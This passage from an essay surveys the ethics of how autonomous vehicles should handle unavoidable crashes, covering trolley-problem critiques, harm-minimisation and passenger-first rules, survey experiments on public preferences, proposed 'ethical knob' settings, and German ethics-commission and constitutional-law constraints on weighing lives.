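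These objections weaken the claim about selection but don't refute it. A car that always brakes in its lane has a policy that determines who gets hurt, namely the people already in its path. Its designers can foresee this, even though the car never compares one victim with another. Hölzer recommends that policy, at least until cars can predict the results of a swerve much better. The argument rests partly on UN Regulation 157, which covers level 3 lane-keeping systems. It lets a car swerve only if this is at least as safe for everyone as braking, doesn't cause a collision with anyone in its new path, and doesn't force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. A car that meets these conditions would never swerve into the elderly man to save its five passengers.

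Davnall and Hölzer both think engineers should stop worrying about dilemmas, yet each provides a rule for unavoidable crashes and a justification for it, which is all that the conclusion of the original argument requires. They reject the assumption that the rule must specify how the car should compare victims.

### How often such a choice arises

Nobody appears to have published a count of crashes in which a driver, human or automated, could choose between victims. Crash reports record who hit whom but seldom which other paths were open, so a researcher would have to reconstruct each crash. Axios' *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* (2019) states that there is no evidence that human drivers face instant choices between two fatal outcomes with no alternative. The lack of evidence may mean that such choices are extremely rare, but a driver who braked in panic would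 also leave no record of the other available paths. An autonomous car can compare hundreds of paths in the time a person takes to react, so it might have options in a crash where a human driver had none.

Some philosophers reply that even very rare events will happen if cars drive far enough. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* illustrates this with a hypothetical rate of one case per 12 billion miles. That rate would produce about 1,000 cases a year if cars drove 12 trillion miles a year, far more than any present fleet drives. If Apollo Go's fleet kept driving as much as it did in the third quarter of 2026, it would meet one such case roughly every 140 years.

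The rarity of real dilemmas creates a further problem for a special rule. Suppose real dilemmas occur once in 12 billion miles and the software wrongly detects one once in a billion miles, which would be an extraordinarily low error rate. The car would then apply the rule in twelve false dilemmas for every real one. If the rule were to hit one person to save five, the car would hit twelve people for no reason for each time it saved five. A rule only to brake does much less damage when the software is wrong. Designers therefore have a reason to avoid the special rule even if they are certain it gives the right answer in a real dilemma.

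### Nyholm and Smids on trams and cars

Nyholm and Smids agree that autonomous cars will face unavoidable crashes, and their argument doesn't depend on such crashes being rare. They argue that the literature on the trolley problem is a poor place to look for guidance, because the decisions it describes differ from those about cars in three ways.

The bystander in Thomson's trolley problem decides alone, in a few seconds. The important decisions about a car come long before the crash, when designers settle how it will respond, and Nyholm and Smids think that citizens, lawyers, ethicists, engineers and manufacturers should all take part. These people can consider anything they find relevant, while the bystander knows only that there are five people on one track and one on the other. Different principles may suit the two situations. For example, keeping the expected number of deaths low might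 be a reasonable aim for a policy but a poor standard for judging a driver who had half a second to react.

Nyholm and Smids next discuss responsibility, which trolley cases leave out. The philosopher Allen Wood objects that in real life the law would forbid a bystander to touch the switch and hold her criminally responsible for any death she caused. He concludes that the cases are useless for moral philosophy. Nyholm and Smids think this goes too far, but agree that nobody can ignore responsibility when cars share the road with people. In their example, the truck driver left the lane and the man on the pavement did nothing wrong. After the crash, the man's family would want to know who had decided that the car should hit him.

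Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues on grounds of responsibility that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk. Lawlor holds this while granting that a bystander should divert the tram. If this is right, a designer can accept the usual verdict about the tram and still reject the corresponding manoeuvre for a car.

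The last difference is that the bystander knows what will happen on each track, while the car must choose between risks. In the truck case, the outcome depends on how heavily loaded the truck is, whether its driver steers back or brakes in the last half second, how slippery the road is, whether the passengers are wearing seat belts, and whether the man on the pavement jumps clear. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* adds that the car makes a sequence of these uncertain decisions, while the bystander makes only one choice.

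Probabilities can change the moral answer. Suppose that staying in lane gives each of the five passengers a 50% chance of death, or 2.5 expected deaths in total. If swerving gave the pedestrian a 1% chance of death, many people would think it right to swerve. If swerving were certain to kill him, many would refuse, even though one expected death is still fewer than 2.5. The standard trolley cases don't help us find where between 1% and 100% their answer changes, because every outcome in those cases is certain.

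### Himmelreich's case for studying ordinary driving

Himmelreich thinks trolley cases also draw attention away from more common problems. His main example is a car that approaches a pedestrian crossing with a limited view. A human driver slows down by feel, but a designer has to specify how much the car should slow, given the time of day, the neighbourhood, and whether another car is close behind. Copying human drivers doesn't solve this problem, because studies have found that drivers yield differently depending on a pedestrian's age and race.

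The same decision also applies to every car in the fleet. Suppose that each of Waymo's 400,000 or so weekly rides passes five crossings with a poor view, and that a slightly faster approach raises the chance of hitting someone by one in ten million per crossing. No individual driver would notice the difference, but over the fleet's 100 million or so crossings a year, about ten more people would be hit. At the imagined rate of one dilemma per 12 billion miles, the same fleet might drive for decades without having to choose between victims.

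Commercial incentives can influence these choices too. In the United States, damages for a death depend partly on the income that the victim's dependants have lost. A company that wanted to keep its liability steady would therefore have a reason to have its cars drive more carefully in rich districts than in poor ones. A designer who studied only the tunnel problem could miss this incentive.

Himmelreich also argues that trolley cases lead to the wrong kind of answer, because they are about what one person should do. People disagree deeply about that, yet a society has to agree on how cars will behave, so it needs a political settlement that people with different moral views can accept. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* takes up this objection and stresses the law. A company that puts cars on the streets of San Francisco or Guangzhou can't ignore the criminal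 code the way a philosopher can when asking whether one may push a man off a bridge.

### Keeling's defence of the thought experiments

Keeling answers these objections without claiming that dilemmas are common. Critics who call the cases irrelevant because they won't happen assume that we can learn only from real situations. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, describes a gas whose particles take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, yet engineers can learn a good deal about real gases from the law. Similarly, a simplified case may show which features make an action right or wrong, and real actions can have those features too.

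One of Keeling's own cases resembles traffic more than the tram case does. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A nearby autonomous car can brake and let the motorcycle kill several pedestrians, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but deflecting the skid. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks it may brake, because killing someone is worse than letting others die. Keeling uses the case against De Freitas and colleagues, who had written that avoiding harm is any driver's main safety goal. But a main goal needn't be the only thing that matters, so they could accept Keeling's verdict and keep their claim.

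On the difference between certainty and risk, Keeling uses the standard formula for choosing under uncertainty:

expected value of an action = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + …

Each p is the probability of an outcome, and each u is its moral value. A designer needs both. Trolley cases provide no probabilities, but they may help to settle the values. Suppose that accelerating has a 30% chance of killing the motorcyclist, while braking leaves a 35% chance that the motorcycle kills one pedestrian. If every death counts as −100, accelerating scores −30 and braking −35, so the car should accelerate. If letting the pedestrian die counts as only −80, braking scores −28 and becomes the better choice. The probabilities are the same in both calculations, so the decision depends on whether killing is worse than letting die, a distinction that philosophers have studied mainly through trolley cases.

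This reply works only if a moral rule can be turned into a number and multiplied by a probability, and some rules are hard to convert this way. "Never kill an innocent person" can't mean "never take any risk of killing one", or nobody could drive. It might mean that no manoeuvre may carry more than a 1% risk of killing a bystander. Two manoeuvres with a 0.8% risk each would be permissible separately, but a plan that combined them would carry a risk of about 1.6% and break the rule. Someone who had settled every trolley case would still have to solve this problem.

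The comparison with gases also has a weakness. Physicists can measure a real gas to find where the ideal law fails, for instance at very high pressure, but nobody can measure whether a verdict about a tram still holds on a wet road with uncertain outcomes. Keeling argues that critics must show that real cases are radically different, and *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* likewise asks them to identify the differences that block the inference. Nyholm and Smids have identified several. Hölzer adds that philosophers have never agreed why the bystander may pull the switch, so designers might do better to drop that verdict than to build on it.

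Keeling answers Himmelreich's political objection by arguing that public acceptance may be necessary for a good policy but isn't sufficient, since the public could accept an immoral rule. People also accept laws against murder and theft that rest partly on moral arguments, so a moral argument about cars needn't divide them. This reply is convincing up to a point, but agreement that murder is wrong doesn't help much with the case of the man on the pavement. Nyholm (2023) returned to the subject in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* and treated the value of the comparison as still in dispute.

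### Isolating a principle and writing a specification

Some philosophers have designed algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return the permitted actions. Keeling concedes that the practical objections to these algorithms are decisive. They require knowledge that a car won't have, such as each person's chance of survival, and they don't fit neural networks that contain no explicit rules. Keeling wants philosophers to explain what matters morally and to work out the method of calculation with engineers as part of the design process.

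Much of the dispute comes from confusing the task of isolating a moral principle with the task of specifying a vehicle's behavior. To isolate a principle, a philosopher changes one feature of a case, holds everything else constant, and asks whether the verdict changes. The case can be strange, and certainty about the outcomes is useful because it removes a distraction. A specification tells a vehicle what to do under stated conditions. It has to use quantities the vehicle can measure, and the vehicle must still behave acceptably when the measurements are wrong. The tunnel problem can help isolate a principle, but it contains almost none of the information a specification needs.

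In a case from Paulo and Kirchmair's 2025 book on moral dilemmas, which Hölzer reviews, the brakes of an empty autonomous car fail as it approaches five pedestrians. The only way to stop it is to steer a small car with one passenger into its path. Paulo and Kirchmair consider this wrong because it would use a person as an obstacle, like pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. A planner that scored its options only by total harm might choose it. An engineer who had thought about the footbridge case could add a constraint against using an occupied vehicle as a barrier, without knowing how often the situation arises.

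Paulo and Kirchmair defend cases of unavoidable crashes as a "laboratory of the mind", and set aside the chance that an object taken for a person isn't one or that a crash won't kill. In a review of their book, Hölzer objects that it also advises regulators, who can't set those chances aside. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, though the review is part of doctoral research and speaks only for its author. A carmaker might well prefer a simple rule that the car should brake, but the objection doesn't depend on who makes it.

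Using dilemmas to test finished software confuses the two jobs most directly. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues that this misapplies thought experiments, with potentially catastrophic consequences, but accepts that dilemmas have other proper uses in machine ethics. Suppose a test presents five pedestrians and one passenger, and passes any car that swerves. A company could train its software to pass, and the result would not show whether the car can count pedestrians in the rain or would have slowed down earlier. The test would also treat a moral question as settled, even though Thomson changed her mind about it. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey of the debate, warns that cases with only two options give people unrealistic expectations of what cars face, and that dilemmas built on minute personal details should not directly influence policy.

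*From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* proposes still using difficult situations to reveal how a car behaves, but substantially changing their premises so that they check the car's driving common sense as part of a test on the rules of the road. For example, an examiner might park a van beside a crossing, hide a child-sized dummy behind it, and measure the car's speed before the dummy comes into view.

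## Minimising total harm, and the passenger's own interest

The simplest rule for a harm trade-off is to add up the expected harm to everyone at risk and choose the option with the lowest total. In other words, it adds up each person's risk, the probability p of a collision times its severity h:

total harm = p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + … + pₙ × hₙ

The sum counts each person's harm equally, whether they are inside or outside the car. It applies utilitarianism only to injuries, leaving out delay, comfort and everything else people care about.

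In the overtaking example, passing close to the cyclist (option A) causes 5 units of harm in total and swinging wide (option B) causes 6, so the total-harm rule selects A. A passenger-first rule, which protects the people in the car before anyone else, also selects A, but only because the passenger's harm is 0 under A and 2 under B. If the road were narrower and the close pass did the cyclist 8 units of harm, the total-harm rule would select B. The passenger-first rule would still select A, even if the cyclist's harm were 80 units.

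Intermediate rules count harm to the passenger w times as much as harm to anyone else, for different values of w. Option A still scores 5, and option B scores 4 + 2w, so the car chooses A, the close pass, whenever w is above one half. A designer who wants the wide pass would have to count the passenger's injuries less than half as much as a stranger's. Some people might accept that because only the passenger gains from the overtaking, but the total-harm rule ignores who gains.

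*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) offers an argument for minimising total expected deaths. Suppose a car can go straight, which gives one pedestrian a 90% chance of death, or swerve, which gives each of three passers-by a 60% chance. Going straight means 0.9 expected deaths and swerving means 1.8. If you are equally likely to be any of these four people, your chance of dying is 0.9 ÷ 4, or 22.5%, if the car goes straight, and 45% if it swerves. Maximin would have the car swerve, because 60% is better than 90% for the worst-off person, but this would double your risk. When everyone is equally likely to be in any position, minimising total expected deaths also minimises each person's risk. Real road users don't have equal chances of being in each position, since a cyclist who never enters a car will never be the passenger.

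### What the sum needs

To calculate the total, a planner needs a model that turns a predicted collision into a predicted injury. Researchers usually fit such models to crash records. A common form is the logistic curve:

probability of serious injury = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × v))

Here v is the impact speed, and a and b are constants fitted to the records. Pedestrians and car occupants need separate curves. People often don't report collisions in which nobody was hurt, so a curve fitted to reported crashes can overstate the danger of a light impact.

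The planner then has to put different injuries on one scale. The Abbreviated Injury Scale only ranks them, but governments have attached numbers to its grades to compare road projects. The US Department of Transportation has valued a minor injury at 0.3% of a death and a critical one at 59.3%. By those values, 334 minor injuries outweigh one death. Many people would reject this and say that no number of minor injuries is as bad as a death.

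A rule that always puts preventing death first is hard to program, because a planner works mostly with small probabilities. Under such a rule, the car would have to accept a thousand certain broken arms to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone. A designer can avoid this by ignoring risks of death below some threshold, but must then choose the threshold.

Even a small change to the scale can reverse a decision. In another of Contissa and colleagues' cases, going straight will paralyse one pedestrian's legs, and swerving will leave three passers-by without the use of one leg each. They value the first injury at 0.6 of a death and the second at 0.3. Going straight therefore totals 0.6 and swerving 0.9, so the car should go straight. If the designer had valued the second injury at 0.19, swerving would total 0.57 and the car should swerve. It is hard to imagine evidence that would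 settle whether 0.19 or 0.3 is correct.

### The motorcyclist with the helmet

Noah Goodall's best-known objection to the rule concerns a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Suppose the impact has a 60% chance of killing the rider without a helmet and a 40% chance of killing the other. Under the total-harm rule, the car steers into the rider with the helmet, who becomes the target because they took a precaution. For the same reason, it would steer towards people who had paid for a safer car.

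A defender of the rule can reply that the sum should include the effects of the rule itself. If riders knew that wearing a helmet made a car more likely to steer into them, some might stop wearing one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 helmeted riders crash each year and that a helmet cuts the chance of death in an ordinary crash from 6% to 4%. If 1% of them gave up their helmets, two more would die each year. Targeting the helmeted rider saves 0.2 expected deaths per dilemma, so it would take ten such dilemmas a year to offset those two deaths. On these figures, someone who wants the fewest deaths should probably program the car to ignore helmets.

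This reply depends on riders changing their behaviour, and they probably wouldn't. Few would hear of the rule, and a sensible rider who did would keep the helmet, since ordinary crashes are far more common than dilemmas. Minimising total harm would then again mean hitting the helmeted rider. The complaint about fairness would remain, because the rider bought protection and the car gave the benefit to someone who hadn't.

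A designer who accepts that complaint could estimate the harm to an average motorcyclist without considering whether the rider wears a helmet. But a car body is also protection that someone paid for, and a planner that ignored it would treat hitting a pedestrian as no worse than hitting a car with one person in it. The designer therefore needs a reason to ignore the helmet but count the car body, and the total-harm rule doesn't provide one.

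### Bystanders and people who cause the danger

The rule also permits a car to kill a bystander if this saves enough other people. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović objects that this treats the bystander merely as a means. A customer uses a delivery driver to get a pizza, and the driver uses the customer to earn a wage, but this is acceptable because both would agree to it. We can't presume that the driver would also agree to be run over to stop the customer's car from hitting a truck.

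In that example the driver's body stops the car, much as the large man's body stops the tram in the footbridge case. In Nyholm and Smids' case of the man on the pavement, the five passengers would be just as safe if the pavement were empty, so a constraint against using people as barriers would not protect him. Bracanović's test of presumed consent is broader and would probably rule out the swerve onto the pavement too. Like a ban on killing, however, it needs a threshold for risk, because otherwise it would forbid all driving.

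Bracanović adds an objection that utilitarians might accept, based on John Harris's survival lottery, a thought experiment in which a computer picks a healthy person at random whenever doctors could save two or more patients with that person's organs. The scheme would save lives, but it might also spread so much fear that people would be worse off. Bracanović thinks cars programmed to sacrifice some people for others could have similar effects. The comparison fits the man on the pavement, who was safe until the car turned towards him, much better than it fits people already in the path of an unavoidable crash, who are in danger whatever the rule.

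The sum is also the same whoever created the danger. If two adults run across against a red light and the car can avoid them only by hitting one person waiting at the kerb, the rule would have it swerve into that person. A designer could give less weight to harm to people who cause a danger. At a weight of 40%, the two runners would count as 0.8 of a person, and the car would brake instead of swerving. But the car would have to determine fault in a fraction of a second, and a small child who runs into the road causes the danger but doesn't deserve to count for less.

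Experiments suggest that people give some extra protection to the person outside the car. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, asked German participants whether a car should kill its one passenger or one pedestrian. Most chose the passenger, although one person would die either way. When the car carried several passengers, participants were more inclined to choose the pedestrian. In one of the two experiments that varied the number of passengers, this was true even of participants who were asked to imagine being the pedestrian. Those who protected the pedestrian may have thought that the passengers had brought the danger with them, or that a pedestrian is more vulnerable, but the experiments don't separate these reasons.

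### The moral case for putting the passenger first

There is a moral case, as well as a selfish one, for programming a vehicle to put its passengers first. A taxi driver has special responsibilities to passengers, who have trusted the driver with their lives. Most people also think they may give their own survival some priority over a stranger's.

The law partly supports this view. Contissa and colleagues consider a driver who did nothing to cause an emergency and can survive only by staying on course and killing several pedestrians. They argue that the driver could claim necessity, a defence for someone who breaks the law to escape a serious danger that they did not create and cannot otherwise avoid. The act must also be proportionate to the danger.

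A programmer's position is different because their own life is not in danger. Some legal systems might still allow the defence when one life is at stake on each side. But Contissa and colleagues think no jurisdiction would justify a programmer who decided in advance that a car should kill several pedestrians to save one passenger. They also think a programmer can't use the excuse that letting people die is less bad than killing, which is available to a driver who stays on course to avoid killing a passer-by. The programmer chooses in advance both what the car does and what it refrains from doing.

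An absolute passenger-first rule is very hard to defend, since it would require the car to run someone over to spare its passenger a sprained wrist. A more plausible version gives the passenger extra weight, perhaps twice that of a stranger, and a company that adopts it should be able to explain why it chose that weight. The company would also need another rule for the many miles that robotaxis drive without a passenger.

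### The social dilemma experiments

Carmakers may also put passengers first because customers want it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) tested this in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Science* in 2016, using six online surveys with a total of 1,928 US residents. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

| Study | People | What participants had to judge | Result |
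|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Whether the car should kill one passenger or ten pedestrians | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger |
| 2 | 451 | The same choice, with 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved of the sacrifice when it saved one pedestrian; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely they were to buy each type of car, imagining a relative aboard | Median of 19 out of 100 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects passengers |
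| 4 | 267 | How to divide 100 points among algorithms | A car that kills its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Whether the law should enforce the sacrifice | Mean agreement was below 50 out of 100 in every scenario; in the most favourable one, the 95% confidence interval was 33 to 46 |
| 6 | 393 | How likely they were to buy a car under such a law | Median of 21 with the law, 59 without it |

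Study 3 shows the conflict most clearly. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which tested language models on a version of the study, describes a car on a bridge with you and a relative inside. The car can either kill 20 pedestrians or plunge into the river and kill you both. Participants in the original study still rated the sacrifice as moral, with a 95% confidence interval of 54 to 66 on a 100-point scale, but they didn't want to buy a car that would sacrifice them.

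Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each person gains by leaving the cooperation to others. Governments often solve such problems by requiring everyone to cooperate, but participants opposed this requirement and were less willing to buy a car subject to it. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that a law meant to save lives could cause more deaths by delaying a safer technology.

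A law requiring autonomous vehicles to minimise deaths in dilemmas could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delayed their adoption. Suppose a country has 10,000 road deaths a year, autonomous vehicles would prevent 5,000 of them, and the law would prevent ten more. If the law delayed adoption by a year, it would take 500 years to make up the loss.

The warning depends on people refusing to buy the cars, and the surveys are weak evidence that they would. Participants answered after imagining their own deaths in scenarios where the outcomes were certain, and no one had to spend any money. A real buyer who thought about the odds might care more about how well the car brakes. Bonnefon and colleagues cautioned that their results captured opinion at the very beginning of a public debate and might not last.

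### Replications and challenges

Later studies have reproduced parts of the pattern. Mayer and colleagues report that Liu and Liu also found people more inclined to use a car that protects its passengers, and to pay extra for it. But Martin, Kusev and colleagues suspected that the original study's questions had produced the conflict. In their 2017 commentary, *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, they argued this because participants imagined themselves only inside the car, although everyone who buys a car is also sometimes a pedestrian.

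Martin, Kusev and van Schaik then tested this in three experiments with 300 people each, reported in *Autonomous Vehicles*. In the first, participants divided £50,000 between a car that would swerve and kill its passenger and one that would stay on course and kill ten pedestrians. Those who imagined being the passenger gave £10,040 less to the car that would swerve. Others, who read that they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians, gave it £30,027 more. The second experiment had similar results, with the first group giving £5,973 less to the car that would swerve and the second group giving £28,360 more.

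These results show that answers depend strongly on the perspective in the question, but not that the social dilemma would disappear when people buy cars. Your own car's setting protects you only while you are inside it, and when you are on foot you depend on the settings of other people's cars. A question in which you could be either the passenger or a pedestrian is therefore closer to asking which rule all cars should follow. Bonnefon and colleagues had already found that people favour saving the greater number when asked about a rule for all cars.

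In the third experiment, when participants imagined only the passenger's side, with a relative in the car, they rated staying on course as more moral than swerving, by 1.2 points on average. This also conflicts with the original study, in which Bonnefon and colleagues found that people still approved of the sacrifice in that situation. The two teams used different scales, which may explain some of the difference, but moral support for the total-harm rule seems less stable than the 2015 surveys suggested.

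Mayer and colleagues asked people what the car should do, not what they would buy. Participants were most willing to sacrifice the passenger when they imagined being a pedestrian and least willing when they imagined being the passenger. Still, in an online panel of 365 people, most of those imagining themselves as the passenger would sacrifice themselves to save two or more pedestrians. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), a virtual-reality driving study, also found that people were more willing to sacrifice themselves when they could save more people.

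People may say they would sacrifice themselves because it makes them look good. Mayer and colleagues checked this with a method that hides individual answers. Participants consider a sensitive statement and an unrelated one, such as whether their birthday falls in November or December, and report only whether their answers to both are the same. Researchers know how common such birthdays are, so they can estimate the sensitive answer for the whole group but not for any one person. They found no sign that a wish to look good had inflated people's stated willingness to sacrifice themselves. This doesn't show that the same people would buy a car that might sacrifice them, since someone can sincerely believe a sacrifice is right and still avoid a car that might require it.

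People may accept a risk to themselves more readily than certain death. In Krügel's representative survey in Germany, participants saw interactive pictures of ordinary traffic and were asked how the car should drive. They were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users, so the conflict between minimising total harm and protecting the passenger may be milder in manoeuvres such as overtaking than in crashes where someone must die.

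### An ethical setting that the passenger chooses

Contissa and colleagues propose an "ethical knob" that lets the passenger choose how the car decides. The egoistic setting always saves the passenger, the altruistic setting always sacrifices the passenger to save others, and the impartial setting minimises deaths. When no passenger is in danger, the car minimises deaths whatever the setting.

For uncertain outcomes, they describe a knob that turns smoothly from 0 to 1. Its position x is the weight on the passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight on the other person's life. Each option's score is the risk of death multiplied by the weight on the life at risk, and the car chooses the option with the lower score. Suppose x is 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight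 scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, going straight would score 0.28, so the car would go straight.

In effect, the passenger chooses how many times greater the pedestrian's risk must be before the car swerves. At a setting of 0.6, it must be more than 1.5 times the passenger's risk. At 0.95, it must be more than 19 times, so the car would hit a pedestrian who was certain to die rather than expose its passenger to a 10% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that any such setting should be legal, and think the manufacturer should be liable along with the passenger if the knob allows an illegal setting. In the overtaking example, the car passes close to the cyclist at every setting above one third, so an egoist and an impartial passenger would get the same manoeuvre.

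Contissa and colleagues' main legal argument is that a passenger who sets the knob is protecting their own life and may therefore be able to claim necessity, which a programmer often could not. But necessity requires a present danger, and the passenger might set the knob weeks before the crash. They answer that the passenger had foreseen such a danger. However, they also think that choosing in advance removes the driver's excuse of merely letting people die, and a court might decide that choosing in advance weakens the necessity defence too.

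They also expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings, which could discourage people from choosing them. The extra charge might be tiny. At the hypothetical rate of one dilemma per 12 billion miles, a car that drives 12,000 miles a year would face one every million years. If the selfish setting caused one extra death each time, at a cost of $10 million, an insurer would need to add about $10 a year. The charge would be larger if the same knob also controlled everyday choices such as how much room to leave a cyclist.

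### The argument for one mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that letting people choose their cars' settings freely would leave everyone worse off. Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises their example, which has three people in two cars, each equally likely to be in either. If both cars protect their own occupants, a crash causes 1.5 expected deaths. If both must minimise deaths, it causes 1.

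These totals follow if one car carries two people and the other carries one, the occupants of one car must die, and each car has an equal chance of controlling the outcome. A selfish car in control saves its own occupants, so one or two people die, or 1.5 on average. A car that minimises deaths always saves the pair. The same assumptions give your own chance of dying under each combination of settings:

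| Your car | Other car minimises deaths | Other car protects its occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Protects its occupants | 1/6 | 1/2 |

If your car protects you and the other car minimises deaths, you live whenever your car is in control, which is half the time. The other half, you die only if you are the one travelling alone, which has a probability of one third. Your total risk of dying is therefore 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6.

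You are safer if your car's setting is selfish, whichever setting the other car has. But if both owners reason this way, each faces a risk of 1/2 instead of the 1/3 they could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is worse for all of them. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government should require every car to minimise harm to everyone affected.

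The argument works only if people are equally likely to travel alone or with a companion. Under the mandatory rule, someone who always travels alone would die in every crash of this kind, compared with half of them if all cars put their own passengers first. Someone who always travels with a companion would survive every one. A solo commuter therefore has a self-interested reason to oppose the rule, and anyone subject to it has a reason to avoid travelling alone.

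Bracanović objects that a mandatory setting moves a life-and-death moral decision from the individual to the state. A popular vote wouldn't fix this, since a majority can approve something wrong. But he also rejects personal settings, because most people would choose selfish ones, and proposes that cars should have no rules for choosing one life over another. In the three-person example, cars that ignored numbers and picked at random would cause 1.5 deaths per crash on average, as many as selfish cars and 0.5 more than cars that minimise total harm. Anyone who agrees with Bracanović has to think that avoiding the choice justifies those extra deaths.

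Supporters of a mandatory rule also cite computer simulations. Sell (2023), in *Ethical decision-making in autonomous vehicles*, reports that Kumfer and Burgess ran ten rounds of 10,000 simulations to compare ethical systems. The utilitarian system caused the fewest deaths, the next best caused 2.88 times as many, and the worst caused 7.36 times as many. This ranking is not very surprising, since the utilitarian system aims to minimise deaths and the systems were ranked by deaths. The simulations can't show whether the utilitarian system is fair to the people it sacrifices.

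Both proposals were designed mainly for private cars. In a robotaxi, the operator chooses the setting and may have to compensate injured people whether they were inside the car or outside it. The operator therefore has less reason than a private buyer to favour passengers, unless riders would switch to a competitor that promised to protect them first.

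## Equal treatment of the people at risk, in ethics codes and in law

Lawmakers can restrict how a car treats people without specifying what it should minimise. German and EU rules mostly do this, and they combine three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that personal characteristics, such as age, sex or health, must not affect how well a car protects someone. The second is that people outside the car must not rank below the people in it. The third is about whether a car may endanger one person to spare several, and the texts differ on this.

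A designer can accept any of these claims without the others. A car that always saves the larger group ignores personal characteristics but decides by the number of people. A car that always protects its passenger also ignores personal characteristics, but it gives people outside the car lower priority. A car that chose at random would satisfy the rules on personal characteristics and outsiders, but it would be as likely to let five people die as one.

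These rules don't settle the overtaking example. The table of harms contains no personal characteristics, so a ban on weighing them has no effect. The rule about outsiders caps the weight on the passenger's harm at 1, since a higher weight would make a stranger's injury count for less than the passenger's. The car passes close to the cyclist at a weight of 1 and swings wide at a weight below one half, and both settings comply with the rules.

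### The German Ethics Commission

Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission on automated driving in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it, and its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The members agreed on 20 rules, which the transport ministry, then known as BMVI, published in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Most of the rules are about crash prevention, liability, data and the handover between car and driver. Rules 7 to 9 are about trade-offs between harms.

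Under rule 7, a car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. The members knew that a car avoiding a person might cause an oil spill by hitting a road tanker, or cut off a city's power by hitting the wrong installation. They kept the rule because existing technology could follow it and it would give the right result in most cases.

In Rule 8, the Ethics Commission said that nobody could standardise or program a decision between one human life and another in an ethically unquestionable way. It reasoned from German criminal law, under which a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court may later find the driver not culpable because of the pressure of the moment. A programmer who wrote the same choice into software would need a general permission in advance, which does not exist.

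The report also considers the driver's autonomy. A driver on a hillside road who can save several children only by driving over the cliff may choose to die for them. If a programmer makes that choice, even correctly, someone else has decided that the driver should die. This is a good objection to a rule that imposes sacrifice, but it doesn't show how to avoid deciding. A car with no rule for this situation will still do something, and a robotaxi passenger gets no choice either way.

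Rule 9 strictly prohibits distinctions by personal features such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". The rule also forbids people involved in creating the risks of traffic to sacrifice those who are not involved.

### Why age should not count

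The ban on using personal characteristics is the least disputed part of these texts, but it isn't obviously right. Lin describes a car that must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother. The girl might have 75 years left and the grandmother nine, so a utilitarian who counts years of life has a clear reason to protect the girl. Many survey respondents would protect her too.

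Defenders of the ban answer that people have equal worth at every age. If years of life counted, so would serious illness, and a cancer patient would get less protection than a healthy person of the same age. There is also a political worry that a government that approved such weights would in effect be publishing a ranking of its citizens. Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* quotes the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, who sat on the Ethics Commission, as insisting that programmers should not decide who lives and who dies.

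Age differs from sex or disability in that old people were once young. A rule that favoured children would help each of us early in life and disadvantage us later. If it applied for a whole lifetime, it could raise everyone's life expectancy. People who are already 80 when the rule begins would only be disadvantaged. That is a serious objection, but it would no longer apply after a few generations. A permanent ban on weighing age therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on what would benefit people over their lives, such as human dignity, which is the justification in Germany.

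### The ruling on hijacked aircraft

Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, makes human dignity inviolable. Its most important application to choices between lives is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006). The judgment struck down section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act, which the German parliament had passed after the attacks of September 2001. The section had allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone was about to use as a weapon against human lives.

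Its argument starts from the idea that the state must never treat a person as a mere object. The passengers and crew of a hijacked plane have no control over what happens to them. If the state shoots the plane down, it alone decides that they will die and uses their deaths to rescue others, so it treats them as objects, just as the hijackers do. In a commentary on the case, Lepsius summarizes the result as a ban on deliberately killing innocent people in this way, because doing so violates their right to life.

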